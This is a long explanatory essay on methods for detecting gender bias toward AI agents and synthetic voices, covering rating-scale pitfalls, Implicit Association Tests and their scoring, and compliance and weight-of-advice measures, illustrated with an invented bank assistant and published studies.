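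The prediction method could be useful in studies of agents. Before customers use the bank's assistants, researchers could tell them to attend to their first reaction and ask how often they expect to follow each voice. They could then compare the answers with what customers do. If customers correctly predict a gap between the voices but rate the two assistants equally, they had access to the bias and left it out of their ratings. If they predict no gap and then show one, limited self-knowledge becomes more plausible. Making the prediction might itself change their behaviour, so a comparison group should skip it. Hahn and Gawronski, in *Facing one's implicit biases*, found in six studies that people who had predicted their IAT results then reported more bias or were readier to admit to it. Many people may ignore or reject their spontaneous reactions until someone asks them to pay attention.

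### Shifting standards

Even people who know their own attitudes and report them honestly can mean different things by the same rating. The Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* describes the psychologist Monica Biernat's "shifting standards" model, in which people judge members of a stereotyped group against what they expect of that group. A woman may seem more aggressive than a man who behaves in much the same way, because people expect less aggression from women. Similarly, someone who rates an agent as "competent" may mean "competent for a female voice".

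In an invented example, people rate two technical-support assistants that follow the same script. Both get 5.5 out of 7 for competence. The researchers then ask how many of 20 faults each assistant would solve, and people say 15 for the male-sounding assistant and 12 for the female-sounding one. Suppose they expect a typical male-sounding assistant to solve 13 and a typical female-sounding one to solve 10:

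| | Male-sounding | Female-sounding |
|---|---|---|
| Faults this assistant would solve | 15 | 12 |
| Faults expected from a typical one | 13 | 10 |
| Difference from expectation | +2 | +2 |
| Competence rating out of 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose an assistant with as many faults as expected gets a 4, and each fault above expectation adds 0.75 points. Each assistant has two more faults than people expect of it, so both are rated 5.5. If people had compared both assistants with a single standard of 11.5 faults, the male-sounding one would have scored about 6.6 and the female-sounding one about 4.4. The equal ratings therefore don't show the three-fault difference between them.

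Scales like the one from 1 to 7 are "slippery" because people can adjust what the numbers mean, according to a description of Biernat's research in Grantome, a database of research grants. A count of faults is a "common rule" scale, since 12 faults is the same number whoever solves them. The model predicts that stereotypes will show up more clearly on common-rule scales. Biernat and Melvin Manis found this pattern in four studies published in 1994, using stereotypes such as the belief that men are more competent and the belief that women have greater verbal ability.

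Those studies concerned people, and there seems to be no published test of shifting standards with gendered agents. The model may not fully apply to agents, because someone who hears a female-sounding assistant could compare it with women, with other female-sounding assistants or with machines in general. If all raters compare agents with machines in general, they apply the same standard to female- and male-sounding agents, and the ratings are comparable.

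Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning each participant one of the two voices and one of the two scales, so that nobody tries to make a rating consistent with an estimate. Because the scales use different units, the researchers would divide each gap between the voices by the standard deviation of answers on that scale. If the standard deviation of the estimates is 4 faults, a gap of 3 faults is 0.75 standard deviations, compared with zero on the rating scale. The estimates are still self-reported, though, so someone who wants to look fair can answer "15" for either voice.

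Shifting standards could also affect studies that did find a difference. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, people rated feminine-looking AI managers as slightly more competent than masculine-looking ones. They may have expected better decisions from the feminine-looking managers, or they may have set a lower standard for them. Asking people how many of each manager's next ten decisions would be right could help distinguish these explanations.

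### Politeness to the agent asking the questions

Answers can also depend on who asks. Reeves and Nass (1996) wrote that a reader would probably say their book was fine if one of them phoned to ask about it, but might be less positive if someone else called. They proposed that people show computers the same courtesy.

Nass, Moon and Carney published the best-known experiments on politeness toward computers in 1999. In the version that Nass describes in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer with a voice tutored people, tested them and praised its own performance. Participants then answered 21 questions about it on the same computer, on another one across the room or on paper. Nass chose expert computer users because they were unlikely to think a machine deserved politeness, but they still gave significantly better ratings on the computer that had taught them. A follow-up with text-based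 computers showed the same pattern.

Politeness hides gender bias in ratings only if it pushes both agents' scores towards the top of the scale, or if people are more polite to the agent they think less of. Suppose customers privately rate a male-sounding savings assistant 5.4 and a female-sounding one 5.0. If each assistant asks "How did I do?" and customers add 0.2 points for the male voice and 0.6 for the female one, both end up with 5.6. If they added half a point to both instead, the gap would stay at 0.4.

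It is uncertain how common this is today. Heyselaar's much larger repetition of the text-only experiment found no difference between the two computers. People may also care less about impressing a machine than about impressing a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that participants tried harder to manage the impression they made when they believed their interviewer was human than when they believed it was a computer. Neither study varied the gender of a voice that asked people to rate it.

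To test whether politeness hides gender bias, researchers could have the agent itself ask half the participants for a rating and give the other half a neutral form, with male and female agents in both groups. If the gender gap appears only on the neutral form, politeness probably hid it in the other group. The form shouldn't look as if it comes from the agent. Nass reports that people in Japan returned a computer's favour to a different computer of the same brand, but not to one of another brand. If politeness spreads in the same way, a form with a bank's logo might not be neutral enough for rating that bank's agent.

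The questionnaire's design can also introduce a gender cue. Tourangeau (2001) discusses evidence that people may react to a computer interface somewhat as they would to a person, including by giving socially desirable answers. People might therefore answer a sexism inventory less candidly when a female voice reads it out than when it appears as plain text.

### General impressions and single acts

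Questionnaire ratings can miss bias when they measure a person's overall view of an agent rather than the specific behaviour that shows bias. A customer who rates a bank's assistant as competent is judging everything it did, while the bank's records show what customers did after one piece of advice. Attitude researchers have known since the 1970s that ratings predict an action better when they concern that same action in the same situation.

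Averaging alone can make a bias very hard to find. Suppose a customer has ten exchanges with the savings assistant. Nine are about balances and opening hours, and the voice doesn't affect how customers rate them. In the tenth, the assistant recommends moving money, and customers rate the recommendation one point lower when the voice is female. If the overall rating is the average of the ten exchanges, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points. With ratings that typically vary by 1.2 points, a researcher would need about 2,260 customers per voice for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking about the recommendation itself would reduce that to about 23 per voice.

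A delayed questionnaire can also misstate bias because it relies on memory. A customer surveyed a week after a conversation may remember that the assistant was pleasant but forget the moment of doubt before ignoring its advice, so the rating could understate the bias. Memory can also exaggerate bias, since people sometimes fill gaps with what they would expect, and those expectations can come from stereotypes.

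The closest evidence from agents is Cui and Yasseri's experiment, in which ratings of AI managers differed by gender only after the award. The larger follow-up experiments cast doubt on this result. Cui and Yasseri also had no measure of behaviour to compare with the ratings.

To test why a questionnaire misses bias, researchers could ask one group about a specific recommendation right after they accept or reject it, a second group about the same recommendation a week later, and a third group for a general rating. A gender gap that appears only in the immediate answers suggests that memory is the problem. If the gap appears in both the immediate and the delayed answers but not in the general ratings, the general question is too broad. Being asked may make people more careful about their next decision, so the question should come after the last decision the researchers intend to analyse.

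### When equal ratings mean no bias

Equal ratings may also mean that people have no bias towards the agents. If researchers explain every null result by saying that participants hid their prejudice or didn't know about it, no questionnaire could prove them wrong. Each explanation in this section therefore needs its own test before it counts as a reason to disbelieve the ratings.

Ratings are often less misleading than these problems might suggest. Nosek's *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation* compared automatic and deliberate preferences for 57 pairs of things and found a positive, statistically significant correlation for 52 of them. The average correlation was a modest 0.36, but unreliable measurement can lower a correlation even when people hide nothing. Jones and Zellou's students rated Spanish-accented tutors as less competent, though this was unflattering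 to admit, and gave male and female voices similar ratings. If social desirability had hidden a gender difference in their ratings, it should have affected the accent ratings too, unless the students worried more about appearing sexist than about appearing prejudiced against an accent.

Failing to find a significant difference does not prove equality. Researchers can test for equality by deciding in advance what gap would be too small to matter, say anything under 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Suppose the bank's two voices differ by 0.05 points. If the standard error is 0.10, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.21, and the researchers can rule out a gap of 0.3 in either direction. With a standard error of 0.25, the interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.46, so they cannot rule out a meaningful bias towards either voice.

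Even the more precise result would show only that the ratings were nearly equal. In the original bank example, customers followed the male-sounding assistant's advice far more often, and the gap was too large to put down to chance. That gap would not show that the customers were biased or that their equal ratings were dishonest, because the female voice might have been harder to understand. The bank could check this by testing several male and female voices that people understand equally well. If the gap in behaviour disappeared, the customers' equal ratings would have been accurate about gender.

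## Reaction-time tests of gender associations

When customers rate a male-sounding and a female-sounding assistant equally, researchers can still look for bias without asking for opinions. In a reaction-time test, they measure how quickly a person responds to two things in combination, such as female voices and the role of assistant, and infer from the speed how closely the person associates them. These tests are implicit only in the sense that participants do not have to report a bias.

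### An IAT for male and female voices

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998. A version for the invented bank could use short recordings of several male-sounding and female-sounding assistants saying the same neutral phrase. It would also need written words for an expert, such as "specialist" and "authority", and for an assistant, such as "helper" and "aide". "Secretary" would be a poor choice because many people already picture a secretary as a woman.

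Participants sort each recording or word as fast as they can with a left or right key. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe a standard sequence of seven blocks, which for the bank would look like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Male voices | Female voices |
| 2 | 20 | Expert words | Assistant words |
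| 3 | 20 | Male voices and expert words | Female voices and assistant words |
| 4 | 40 | Same as block 3 | Same as block 3 |
| 5 | 20 | Female voices | Male voices |
| 6 | 20 | Female voices and expert words | Male voices and assistant words |
| 7 | 40 | Same as block 6 | Same as block 6 |

Participants learn the keys in blocks 1 and 2. In blocks 3 and 4, voices and words alternate, and male voices share a key with expert words. The keys for male and female voices switch in block 5, so female voices share a key with expert words in blocks 6 and 7. Someone who associates men with expertise should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7 and respond faster in them.

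People tend to do better at whichever pairing they meet first, because they have to unlearn it before learning the second. Half the participants should therefore start with female voices and expert words on the same key. Greenwald and colleagues also reduced this order effect by doubling the practice in block 5 or block 6 to 40 trials.

The effect of an unclear voice is less likely to be mistaken for gender bias in the IAT than in the bank's account records. In the IAT the same voice appears in both pairings, so any delay in recognising it should largely cancel out. Other differences between the voices can still distort the result. If the male voices all sound older, for example, the test may detect an association between age and expertise. Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji (2005), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, found that two items per category can be enough for a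 valid test, but with only two male voices it would be hard to rule out a coincidental difference of this kind.

### The D score

The result of an IAT is usually a D score, which is the difference between a person's mean response times in the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times over both:

D = (mean time with female voices and expert words together − mean time with male voices and expert words together) ÷ standard deviation

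Suppose a customer averages 820 milliseconds when female voices share a key with expert words and 700 when male voices do, with a standard deviation of 240. Then D = (820 − 700) ÷ 240 = 0.5. A positive score means the customer was faster when male voices shared a key with expert words, and a negative score means the opposite. As a rough guide, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, treat scores of about 0.15 as slight, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong.

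Dividing by the standard deviation matters because slow responders tend to have larger gaps in milliseconds. A customer who takes twice as long over every response would average 1,640 and 1,400 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 480. The gap doubles to 240 milliseconds, but D is still 0.5. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed data in which raw IAT differences had correlated substantially with response speed, and found that using D removed the problem.

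The 2003 scoring algorithm also has rules for cleaning the data:

- Delete any response that took longer than 10,000 milliseconds.
- Exclude anyone who responded in under 300 milliseconds on more than 10% of trials.
- Optionally, delete the remaining responses faster than 400 milliseconds. Greenwald and colleagues found that this helped very little.
- Penalise errors. Either participants must correct each mistake while the clock runs, or researchers replace the time for the error with the participant's mean correct time in that block plus 600 milliseconds. Adding two standard deviations instead of 600 milliseconds works about as well.
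- Calculate one D from blocks 3 and 6 and another from blocks 4 and 7, then average them.

Greenwald and colleagues chose these rules by comparing scoring methods on thousands of tests taken on a website. The rule about fast responses excluded fewer than 2% of people. In a test about the US presidential candidates George W. Bush and Al Gore, the excluded people sorted 36% of items wrongly, compared with 9% for everyone else, so many of them were probably pressing keys without paying attention. The researchers recommend the rule as a minimum for laboratory studies, where a few careless participants can distort the results more.

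A D score describes a group better than one person. In the website's test of gender and science, scores from the two halves correlated at only about 0.6. Scores correlated at 0.25 with what people said about gender and science, compared with 0.78 in the test about Bush and Gore. Some of that difference may arise because people are reluctant to express a gender stereotype, but people also tend to have clearer opinions about candidates.

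*Gender Career Unconscious Bias in Greece* (2026), a report by the Greek social action organisation KMOP, gives a mean D of 0.17 for 1,145 people who sorted male and female words with career and family words, compared with 0.5 for the bank customer. The standard deviation was 0.35, so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten people had scores that went against the stereotype.

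### Associations with agents or with people

The bank's IAT would be ambiguous in a more basic way, because participants who sort voices as male or female might respond to the idea of men and women in general and pay little attention to the voices being synthetic. Researchers could check by giving another group the same test with recordings of people. Similar scores would suggest that ordinary gender stereotypes carry over to synthetic voices, as the "computers are social actors" account predicts. Weaker scores for the synthetic voices would suggest that people apply the stereotypes less to agents.

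The score is also relative, so a D of 0.5 could come from associating men with expertise, women with assistance, or both. *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces* (Yamaguchi, 2025) describes the same problem in tests that compare robots with humans, where the result could depend entirely on how someone feels about humans.

Yamaguchi used two alternatives that avoid a competing category. In affective priming, a picture appears briefly, followed by a word such as "happy" or "agony", and participants judge only whether the word is positive or negative. If they like what is in the picture, they should recognise positive words faster and negative words more slowly. A bank could play a short clip of one assistant's voice before each word, in place of the picture. Participants would not have to sort the voices by gender, so the purpose of the test would be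 less obvious. To test the stereotype about expertise rather than liking, the bank could have participants classify words as relating to experts or to assistants.

The single-category IAT uses only one target category. Participants might press the same key for female voices and positive words in one block, and for female voices and negative words in another. A separate test would do the same for male voices. Comparing the two tests could show whether a gap between male and female agents comes from a favourable response to one or an unfavourable response to the other.

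Yamaguchi used both tasks to score 50 robot faces, averaging each face's score over participants. The scores reproduced the "uncanny valley", the drop in how much people like robots that look almost but not quite human. Timed tasks can therefore compare individual agents as well as broad categories, so researchers could use them to compare two versions of one robot that differ only in gender cues.

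### What timed studies with robots have measured

Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023), in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, used a gender IAT in an experiment with a robot, but they were studying the robot's bias and its effect on people. In the experiment, 66 students held short debates in pairs of one man and one woman. A small robot with no human features followed a script, turning towards whoever was supposed to speak and then indicating the winner. In one condition it gave the man two minutes and the woman 65 seconds, then chose him as the winner. In another it favoured the woman to the same extent, and in a third it gave them equal time and declared a tie.

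Each student then took a five-block IAT, sorting human first names such as Peter and Jane and words for leadership ("ambitious") and support ("helpful"). After meeting the robot that favoured the man, students were 171 milliseconds slower when female names shared a key with leadership words than when male names did. The gap was 73 milliseconds after the neutral robot. After the robot that favoured the woman, students were 31 milliseconds faster when female names shared a key with leadership words, but the difference was not significant.

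Hitron and colleagues conclude that the robot's behaviour strengthened the stereotype in one case and eliminated it in the other. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 11 pairs per condition. They also compared raw times instead of D scores, and the students who met the robot that favoured the woman were faster overall, at about 940 milliseconds against 1,060 in the other two groups. Faster responding tends to shrink a difference in raw times, though it would not reverse one. Even if the effect is real, it concerns stereotypes about men and women. The study did not vary the robot's gender, so it cannot show whether people are biased toward a male or female robot.

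Other researchers have used timed tests to measure attitudes to robots in general. In a French experiment published in 2020, 37 students saw the word "robot" or "human" and then judged whether another word named an emotion. They were slower to recognise emotions that people tend to regard as uniquely human, such as guilt, after "robot" than after "human". The researchers took a larger delay to mean that a student saw robots as less like humans. They then told each student to switch off NAO, a small humanoid robot that begged them not to. A hidden operator controlled its speech. Twenty-three students switched it off and 14 did not.

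Students with a larger delay were more likely to switch the robot off, whereas a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots did not significantly predict what they did. The researchers present this as evidence that the implicit measure was the better predictor. But the delay alone classified only 25 of the 37 students correctly. Guessing that everyone would switch the robot off would have been right for 23, and the questionnaire alone did no better. Using both measures raised the total to 29, which supports combining them more than it supports replacing the questionnaire. The researchers calculated this accuracy on the same few students they used to fit the prediction, so it would probably be lower in a new group.

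Lee and Yen (2022), in *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward Service Robots in the Hospitality Industry*, gave 108 people a "Robot IAT" comparing human and robot service staff. Scores correlated significantly with participants' stated attitudes and self-reported intention to use such robots. The "gender differences" in the paper's subtitle are between male and female participants, and men may view service robots more favourably than women do.

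Later researchers adapted the Robot IAT to compare two Army reconnaissance robots, one dog-like and the other on tracks. The 113 undergraduates who took it were faster when the dog-like robot shared a key with positive words, but their scores barely correlated with two questionnaires about robots in general. This may be because a person can dislike robots in general and still prefer one that looks like a dog. The design is useful for studying gender bias because both categories are agents, so a researcher could replace them with a male and a female version of the same robot.

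Diana and colleagues compared Dutch and Japanese attitudes in two online experiments. They recruited 669 people, but only 320 completed both the questionnaire and the IATs. In one IAT, participants sorted robots and human faces with good and bad words, and in the other they sorted avatars and human faces. The mean D scores were 0.26 and 0.27 for robots and 0.31 and 0.32 for avatars, all showing a preference for humans. The researchers concluded that the two cultures differed in explicit but not implicit attitudes.

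The evidence for that contrast is weak. In the second experiment, the p-value for the overall difference between the cultures was 0.086 on the questionnaire and 0.07 on the IATs. These values are nearly the same, and neither is significant by the usual standard. The cultures did differ significantly on the part of the questionnaire about interacting with robots, but in the first experiment the difference was mainly in the part about robots and emotions. Demonstrating a dissociation would have required testing whether the cultural difference was larger on the questionnaire than on the IAT.

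Half of the avatars in this study looked female and half male, but Diana and colleagues did not calculate separate scores for the two groups, so their data provide little evidence about gender bias toward avatars. Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues also combined an IAT with self-report in a study with 829 people, but they asked about AI in general.

### The shortage of tests about an agent's gender

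Very few researchers have used timed tests to compare otherwise similar male and female agents. Mitchell and colleagues' 2011 study of synthesized voices is still the clearest example, but it measured how much people liked the voices, not whether they associated male voices with expertise.

In a newer study, *Social associations between voices and semantics affect word learning in voice-AI contexts*, Zellou, Rácz and Barreda taught people 16 invented words. In one condition, female voices spoke words with meanings that people associate with women, such as "flower", and male voices spoke words with meanings associated with men, such as "football". The relationship between voice and meaning affected how people learned the words. This is an indirect sign of gender associations, but it comes from learning rather than response speed.

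In *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024), a study of robot voice design, participants chose whether a picture of a man or a woman better fitted words related to being active or passive. The researchers adapted this task from the IAT to show participants their own biases before training. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) describes a standard seven-block IAT, with first names and words about work and family, for testing whether automatically generated messages can counter stereotypes. Both tasks measure stereotypes about people.

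No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to use a timed test to compare male and female versions of an agent built on a large language model. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply, since they can now give the same model several voices. Letting people talk to both versions before the test would show whether experience with a competent female-sounding agent weakens the association between male voices and expertise.

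### Whether IAT scores predict behaviour

Psychologists have argued for years about whether IAT scores predict behaviour. Nearly all the evidence concerns behaviour toward other people. In *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald and three colleagues combined 122 research reports on many topics and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological responses. Self-report measures had a higher average correlation, at 0.36, but their correlations varied much more and were weaker on socially sensitive topics.

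Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, considered only race and ethnicity and found a lower correlation of about 0.15. They concluded that the IAT gives "little insight into who will discriminate against whom", and no more than explicit measures do. Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) quotes that conclusion in arguing against the test.

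The IAT's developers replied in 2015 that most of the disagreement came from which results each side had included. For attitudes toward Black and white people, their own average correlation was 0.24. Oswald and colleagues had included many correlations that no theory predicted, which lowered the average. The developers also argued that even the lower figure could matter for society, because small effects add up when they apply to many people or to the same person repeatedly.

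Both sides are partly right, as the bank example shows. Suppose half of the customers follow the male voice more often than the female one, and the bank divides 2,000 customers into equal groups with high and low IAT scores. With a correlation of 0.15 between group and behaviour, 575 of the 1,000 high scorers would follow the male voice more often, compared with 425 of the low scorers. That is a big difference across a large bank's customers. But a prediction for a single customer based on the score would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

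The largest of these meta-analyses is Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues' *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018), which covers 217 research reports and 36,071 participants and includes 43 independent results about gender. When the researchers analysed both kinds of measure together and allowed for measurement error, implicit measures made a unique contribution of 0.14 to predicting behaviour, and explicit measures one of 0.11. These standardised coefficients aren't directly comparable with the earlier correlations. Results varied so widely that the researchers expect the correlation in a new study to fall between −0.14 and 0.32.

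Much of that variation depended on study design. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies that set out to test the link, used a standard IAT with clearly opposite attributes, compared behaviour toward two groups, and closely matched the content of the test to the behaviour. It was 0.02 in six studies that scored low on these features. Supporters of the IAT can fairly argue that many weak results came from poorly designed studies. But the 13 studies are a small selection from 217 reports, and the high correlation needs to be confirmed in new studies designed with these features from the start.

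Kurdi and colleagues also found that implicit measures predicted deliberate behaviour about as well as behaviour that is hard to control. This counts against a common argument for using timed tests with agents, which is that the tests should be especially good at predicting snap reactions.

A correlation also doesn't show that the associations cause the behaviour. Patrick Forscher and colleagues examined this in a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies in which researchers tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. Many of the procedures changed scores at least slightly, but these changes did not reliably lead to changes in behaviour. This may be because most of the procedures were brief, and a small shift during a single session may be too weak or short-lived to affect what people do. Until someone shows that a lasting change in scores changes behaviour, it is safer to treat the IAT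 as a possible predictor of behaviour than as a measure of its cause. In Hitron and colleagues' experiment, for example, the change in response times doesn't show that the students would have treated women differently after the debate.

For research on agents, the most useful lesson from this dispute is that a timed test, like a questionnaire, should match the behaviour it is meant to predict. To predict whose savings advice customers will follow, the bank should use words about financial expertise, not general words such as "good" and "bad". It should also record how each customer responds to both voices, because the IAT measures a difference between them. Researchers also need enough participants, about 55 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37 and about 350 for a correlation of 0.15. Most of the studies that Kurdi and colleagues reviewed were far too small, and so is nearly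 every timed study of robots so far.

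## Compliance and reliance as measures of bias

Researchers can study whose requests and advice people follow by having a male or female agent make a request or give advice, then recording what people do. A timed test can't show this, though it may show that people associate men with expertise. The behavioural results depend on how researchers score the behaviour, and people also obey or ignore agents for reasons unrelated to gender.

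### Requests, donations and changed answers

The simplest compliance score is the share of an agent's requests that a participant carries out. Researchers can compare the average score of people who met the male version of the agent with the average score of people who met the female version. They shouldn't treat each request as independent evidence, because someone who obeys the first is more likely to obey the next. Ten requests to each of 50 people therefore provide much less information than one request to each of 500 people.

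A study that makes only one request of each person needs many participants. If 60% of people comply with a male agent and 50% comply with a female one, researchers need about 390 people per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When an agent asks for money, researchers can count how many people give or measure how much they give. Suppose a robot collecting for charity has a male and a female version, and each asks 50 people for a donation. Thirty people give the male robot $2 each, and 20 give the female robot $3 each. The average donation per person asked is $1.20 for both robots, but 60% of people complied with the male robot and 40% with the female one.

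In a quiz, people may give the agent's answer without having been influenced by it, so its influence is better measured by how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing. Suppose participants answer 100 questions, hear the agent's answer to each and can then change their own. They already agree with the agent on 70 questions. On the other 30, they switch to the agent's answer 12 times if it is male and 6 times if it is female. They therefore switch in 40% of their disagreements with the male agent and 20% of those with the female one. Their final answers match the male agent's 82% of the time and the female agent's 76% of the time, which makes the difference look smaller because these figures include the 70 questions on which they already agreed.

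### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can also accept part of the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves toward the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a customer of the invented bank plans to save £40 a month. The assistant recommends £60, and she settles on £50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the recommendation. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at £40 and 1 if she had chosen £60. A negative weight means someone moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they went past it.

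To test for gender bias, the bank could randomly assign the male or female voice to customers who all start at £40 and give them all the same advice. If customers who hear the male voice end at £52 on average and those who hear the female voice end at £48, the average weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The bias is the difference, 0.2.

That difference could arise because everyone moves slightly further for the male voice, or because an extra fifth of customers accept its advice completely while the rest ignore both voices. Researchers can tell these apart by looking at the individual weights as well as the averages.

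The formula also works poorly when the initial answer is close to the advice. A customer who starts at £58, hears a recommendation of £60 and chooses £62 has a weight of 2, although she changed her answer by only £4. If she had started at £60, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. One solution is to set the advice at a fixed distance from each person's initial answer, such as 50% above it. Another is to count any weight above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0, provided the researchers decide this before seeing the results.

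Asking for an initial answer can reduce reliance, since people may stick to a figure they have already given. This would lower the weight they give to advice from both voices and could make the gap between the voices look smaller. Adding a group of customers who hear the advice without answering first would show how large this effect is.

Studies of current AI still measure people's views before and after advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, even the participants who agreed most with the AI did not simply reproduce its recommendation as a yes or no. A count of acceptances and refusals would have missed these partial changes. The experiment did not vary the AI's gender, but the paper describes a problem with comparing AI and human advisers. They tend to give different advice, so the comparison mixes the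 effect of the source with the effect of the content. If researchers select people whose advice resembles the AI's, they no longer have typical human advisers. Studies of gendered agents can avoid this problem by having one language model write the advice and two voices deliver the same words.

### Correct and incorrect advice

People who rely more on a male voice may make more mistakes or fewer, depending on whether its advice is correct. *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman's 2024 doctoral dissertation, cites an audit in which 23 online symptom checkers gave accurate advice about where to seek care in only 57% of cases. Someone who always followed such a tool would often go to the wrong place.

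In an invented example, two clinics each test an assistant with a male and a female voice. Each voice advises on 100 cases in which patients choose between seeing a doctor and treating themselves at home. The advice is correct in 60 cases and wrong in 40. Patients make a good decision when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice.

| | Clinic A, male voice | Clinic A, female voice | Clinic B, male voice | Clinic B, female voice |
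|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 60) | 48 | 48 | 54 | 42 |
| Incorrect advice followed (of 40) | 24 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 72 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 64 | 76 | 76 | 64 |

In each clinic, patients followed the male voice 72 times and the female voice 60 times, so a single reliance score would be the same for both clinics. In clinic A, all the extra reliance on the male voice was on incorrect advice, and it led to 12 more bad decisions. In clinic B, patients rejected correct advice more often from the female voice, and so made 12 fewer good decisions. Researchers who study automation call the first kind of error misuse, or overreliance, and the second disuse.

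An experiment has to include some incorrect advice, and both voices have to give it on the same questions. The incorrect advice should also be plausible. If it is obviously wrong, nobody will follow it from either voice, and the study can't measure whose mistakes people accept.

The accuracy of the advice may affect which gender people trust more. Goodman describes a 2014 experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people saw a picture of a virtual agent and read its advice about managing diabetes. They trusted an older male agent more than an older female one when the advice was right 70% of the time. With younger agents, they trusted the male more only when the advice was right 45% of the time. In 2021 Watkins used voices for a similar task and found nearly the opposite: people trusted the young female voice most when its advice was unreliable. A study that tests only one level of accuracy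 could therefore easily miss a bias that appears at another. Both experiments measured trust, however, so they don't show whose incorrect advice people would have followed.

### Experiments with both behaviour and ratings

In 2000, Lee, Nass and Brave at Stanford published one of the first experiments to compare what people chose with how they rated a gendered voice, using synthetic voices at 220 and 115 hertz. The Petite Geek (2013), a blog that summarises Nass and Brave's book *Wired for Speech*, describes what seems to be the same experiment, with 24 women, 24 men and six dilemmas. In one dilemma, a student called Amy lives with John but has told her parents that her flatmate is a girl. Her parents are coming to visit, and participants decide whether she should ask John to move out temporarily. The computer argues that she should, because the truth would cause unnecessary trouble.

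Participants accepted the male voice's suggestions more often overall, but men and women each rated the voice of their own gender as more trustworthy. Some accounts of the choices emphasise a same-gender preference instead. Crowell, Scheutz and colleagues write in *Gendered Voice and Robot Entities* that women were more persuaded by the female voice, and The Petite Geek adds that men agreed more with the male one. Both patterns can be true at once. If men accept 70% of the male voice's suggestions and 50% of the female voice's, while women accept 55% and 60% respectively, each group favours its own gender, but with equal numbers of men and women the male voice still leads overall, by 62.5% to 55%.

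The choices and the ratings therefore agreed in part. Both showed people favouring their own gender, but the overall advantage for the male voice appeared only in the choices. Gender may really affect the two measures differently (a dissociation), but the sample was too small to establish this. With 24 people per voice, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The choices also concerned fictional characters, so agreeing with the computer had no consequences for participants.

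A donation is a more convincing behavioural measure because people give something up. Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009), in *Persuasive Robotics*, varied the gender of a humanoid robot at the Museum of Science in Boston. After a short interaction, the robot made a persuasive appeal and asked people for a donation, and they then filled in a questionnaire. Men were more likely to donate to the female robot, while women showed little preference.

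In Siegel and colleagues' questionnaire, men generally rated the female robot as more credible, trustworthy and engaging, and women generally favoured the male robot on the same qualities. The preference was much stronger among men for trustworthiness and engagement. Men's donations also favoured the female robot, but women's donations hardly favoured the male robot. Women's preference may have been strong enough to affect their ratings but too weak to affect their donations, or the donation measure may have been too coarse to detect it.

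Siegel and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier ones, since people in Boston preferred agents of the opposite sex and people at Stanford preferred agents of their own. It is hard to say why, because the experiments differ in many ways. People may donate out of sympathy or attraction, but to take advice they need to think that the adviser is right. The Boston robot also had a body, while the Stanford agent was only a voice. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that people comply more with male agents, or with female ones. Both also long predate agents built on large language models, which can respond to a person's objections.

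### Studies of intended reliance

Many later studies rely on self-report, asking people how likely they would be to follow an agent. Goodman gives a good reason for this: an experimenter cannot observe people's real decisions about medical care.

In a study published in 2023, Goodman and Mayhorn examined the perceived gender and pitch of computer-generated voices that gave guidance about medication. People considered the female voice more benevolent and trusted it more. Goodman therefore expected people to trust female voices more in the 2024 dissertation.

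The new study had 150 participants, 77 of them aged 18 to 29 and 73 aged 65 to 78, with equal numbers of men and women. They read 24 descriptions of patients online, each with three possible diagnoses. For each patient, one of four synthetic voices named a diagnosis and recommended immediate care, an appointment or self-care. Participants said how likely they would be to follow the recommendation if they were in that situation, from 1 to 7. After six cases with a voice, they rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The averages, adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust machines, were very similar:

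| Voice | Trust (1 to 5) | Intended reliance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 3.29 | 5.92 |
| Younger female | 3.19 | 5.73 |
| Older male | 3.18 | 5.66 |
| Older female | 3.24 | 5.79 |

The younger male voice scored highest on both trust and intended reliance, but the choice of voice explained only about 2% of the variation in each. The older female voice scored slightly higher than the older male one, so the younger male voice's advantage did not reflect a general preference for male voices. Averaged over age, the male voices scored 0.02 points higher than the female voices on trust and 0.03 points higher on intended reliance. At least 91% of participants identified each voice's gender as intended, so a failure to notice gender is unlikely to explain the small differences.

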